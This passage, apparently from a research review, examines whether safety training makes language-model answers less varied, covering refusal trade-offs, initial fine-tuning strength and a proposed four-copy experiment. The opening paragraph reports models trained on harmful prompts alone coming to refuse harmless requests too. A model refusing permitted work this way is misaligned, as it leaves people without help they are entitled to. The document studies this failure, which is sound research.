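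Early runs used only harmful prompts and rewarded any harmless reply. The reward soon reached its maximum, replies became very short, and the model began refusing harmless requests as well. Refusing everything is perfectly valid under such a reward, but a refusal earns no more than a thoughtful safe answer, so the reward alone doesn't explain why the thoughtful answers disappeared. Refusals may be easier to learn, as Kim and colleagues suggest.

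Adding harmless prompts, with a separate reward for helpfulness, prevented this. Within this method, raising the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% made the models resist more attacks but also refuse more of XSTest's safe prompts. Models that reasoned first resisted more attacks and refused fewer safe prompts than models trained with the same rewards but no reasoning, so this trade-off was not fixed.

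The initial fine-tuning mattered too. Kim and colleagues compared a light version with a heavy one that used about three times the learning rate and twice as many passes through the data. After reinforcement learning, the lightly trained model had the better balance of safety and refusal. They attribute this to its more diverse replies, which gave reinforcement learning a wider range of replies to reinforce. Their evidence, collected before reinforcement learning, is a reward model's scores for eight replies to each harmless prompt. The table also gives the gap between the best score and the average.

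| Initial fine-tuning | Average of 8 replies | Best of 8 replies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very light | 0.893 | 0.947 | 0.054 |
| Light (used in TARS) | 0.912 | 0.950 | 0.038 |
| Heavy | 0.849 | 0.912 | 0.064 |

Kim and colleagues use the best score to measure diversity, because a model that explores more should sometimes find a better reply. But the best score also rises when all the replies get better, and the light version had the highest average score. The light version's replies varied least in quality and the heavy version's varied most, as measured by the gap between best and average scores. The best score also did not predict the final results, since the very light version beat the heavy one on that score but ended with a slightly worse balance of safety and refusal.

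The experiment gives good evidence that lighter initial training helped, but weak evidence that diversity was the reason. The scores would be the same whether eight equally good replies gave eight different answers or repeated one.

### The missing experiment

Testing whether safety fine-tuning itself makes answers more alike requires experiments that change only the safety data and then measure the diversity of valid answers. There appear to be almost no such experiments. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on output diversity, says that researchers widely attribute sameness to post-training driven by safety objectives. It cites, among other studies, a 2024 paper by Kirk and colleagues that compared training methods on summarisation and instruction following. A loss of variety in summaries is evidence about preference training in general, but it is weak evidence about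 the effect of training a model to refuse.

Several studies have half of the design. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) varies the safety data in nearly the right way, pairing one set of harmful prompts with four sets of replies: a single fixed refusal, ten stock refusals, a model's own safe replies, and those replies rewritten in ten styles, from witty to technical. But it tests for a "rebound" effect in training and does not measure how varied the model's answers to other questions became. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) looks for side effects of safety training, but measures them as lost general ability.

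*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) measures both safety and diversity, and finds that adjusting the temperature can largely offset the loss of diversity from alignment. But its alignment runs combined instruction data with safety data, so the loss could have come from either.

Laboratories already have models that could help. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. They had filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of its post-training data, then trained it to answer every query. Anthropic keeps similar versions of its models, with reduced harmlessness training, to find out what they could do for someone with bad intentions. Neither company built these models to study diversity, and comparing them with the standard versions wouldn't fully isolate the effect of refusal, since training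 a model to answer everything may change its answers in other ways.

A cleaner experiment would give four copies of one base model the same post-training except for the safety data. The first copy would get no safety data, and the second would get an equal amount of extra harmless data instead. The third would get safety prompts that are all answered with one fixed refusal, and the fourth would get the same prompts with varied safe replies. Researchers would then sample many answers from each copy to permitted requests, some close to a safety boundary and some far from any, remove the refusals and errors, and measure how much each copy's remaining answers vary.

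Each possible cause should produce a different result. If the model can't tell some valid answers from invalid ones, the loss should be greatest near the boundary between them and shrink as the labels improve. If training on stock refusals narrows the model's style, the copy trained on the fixed refusal should lose the most, even on a question about mice. If any additional fine-tuning narrows a model, the copy given extra harmless data should lose about as much as the others.
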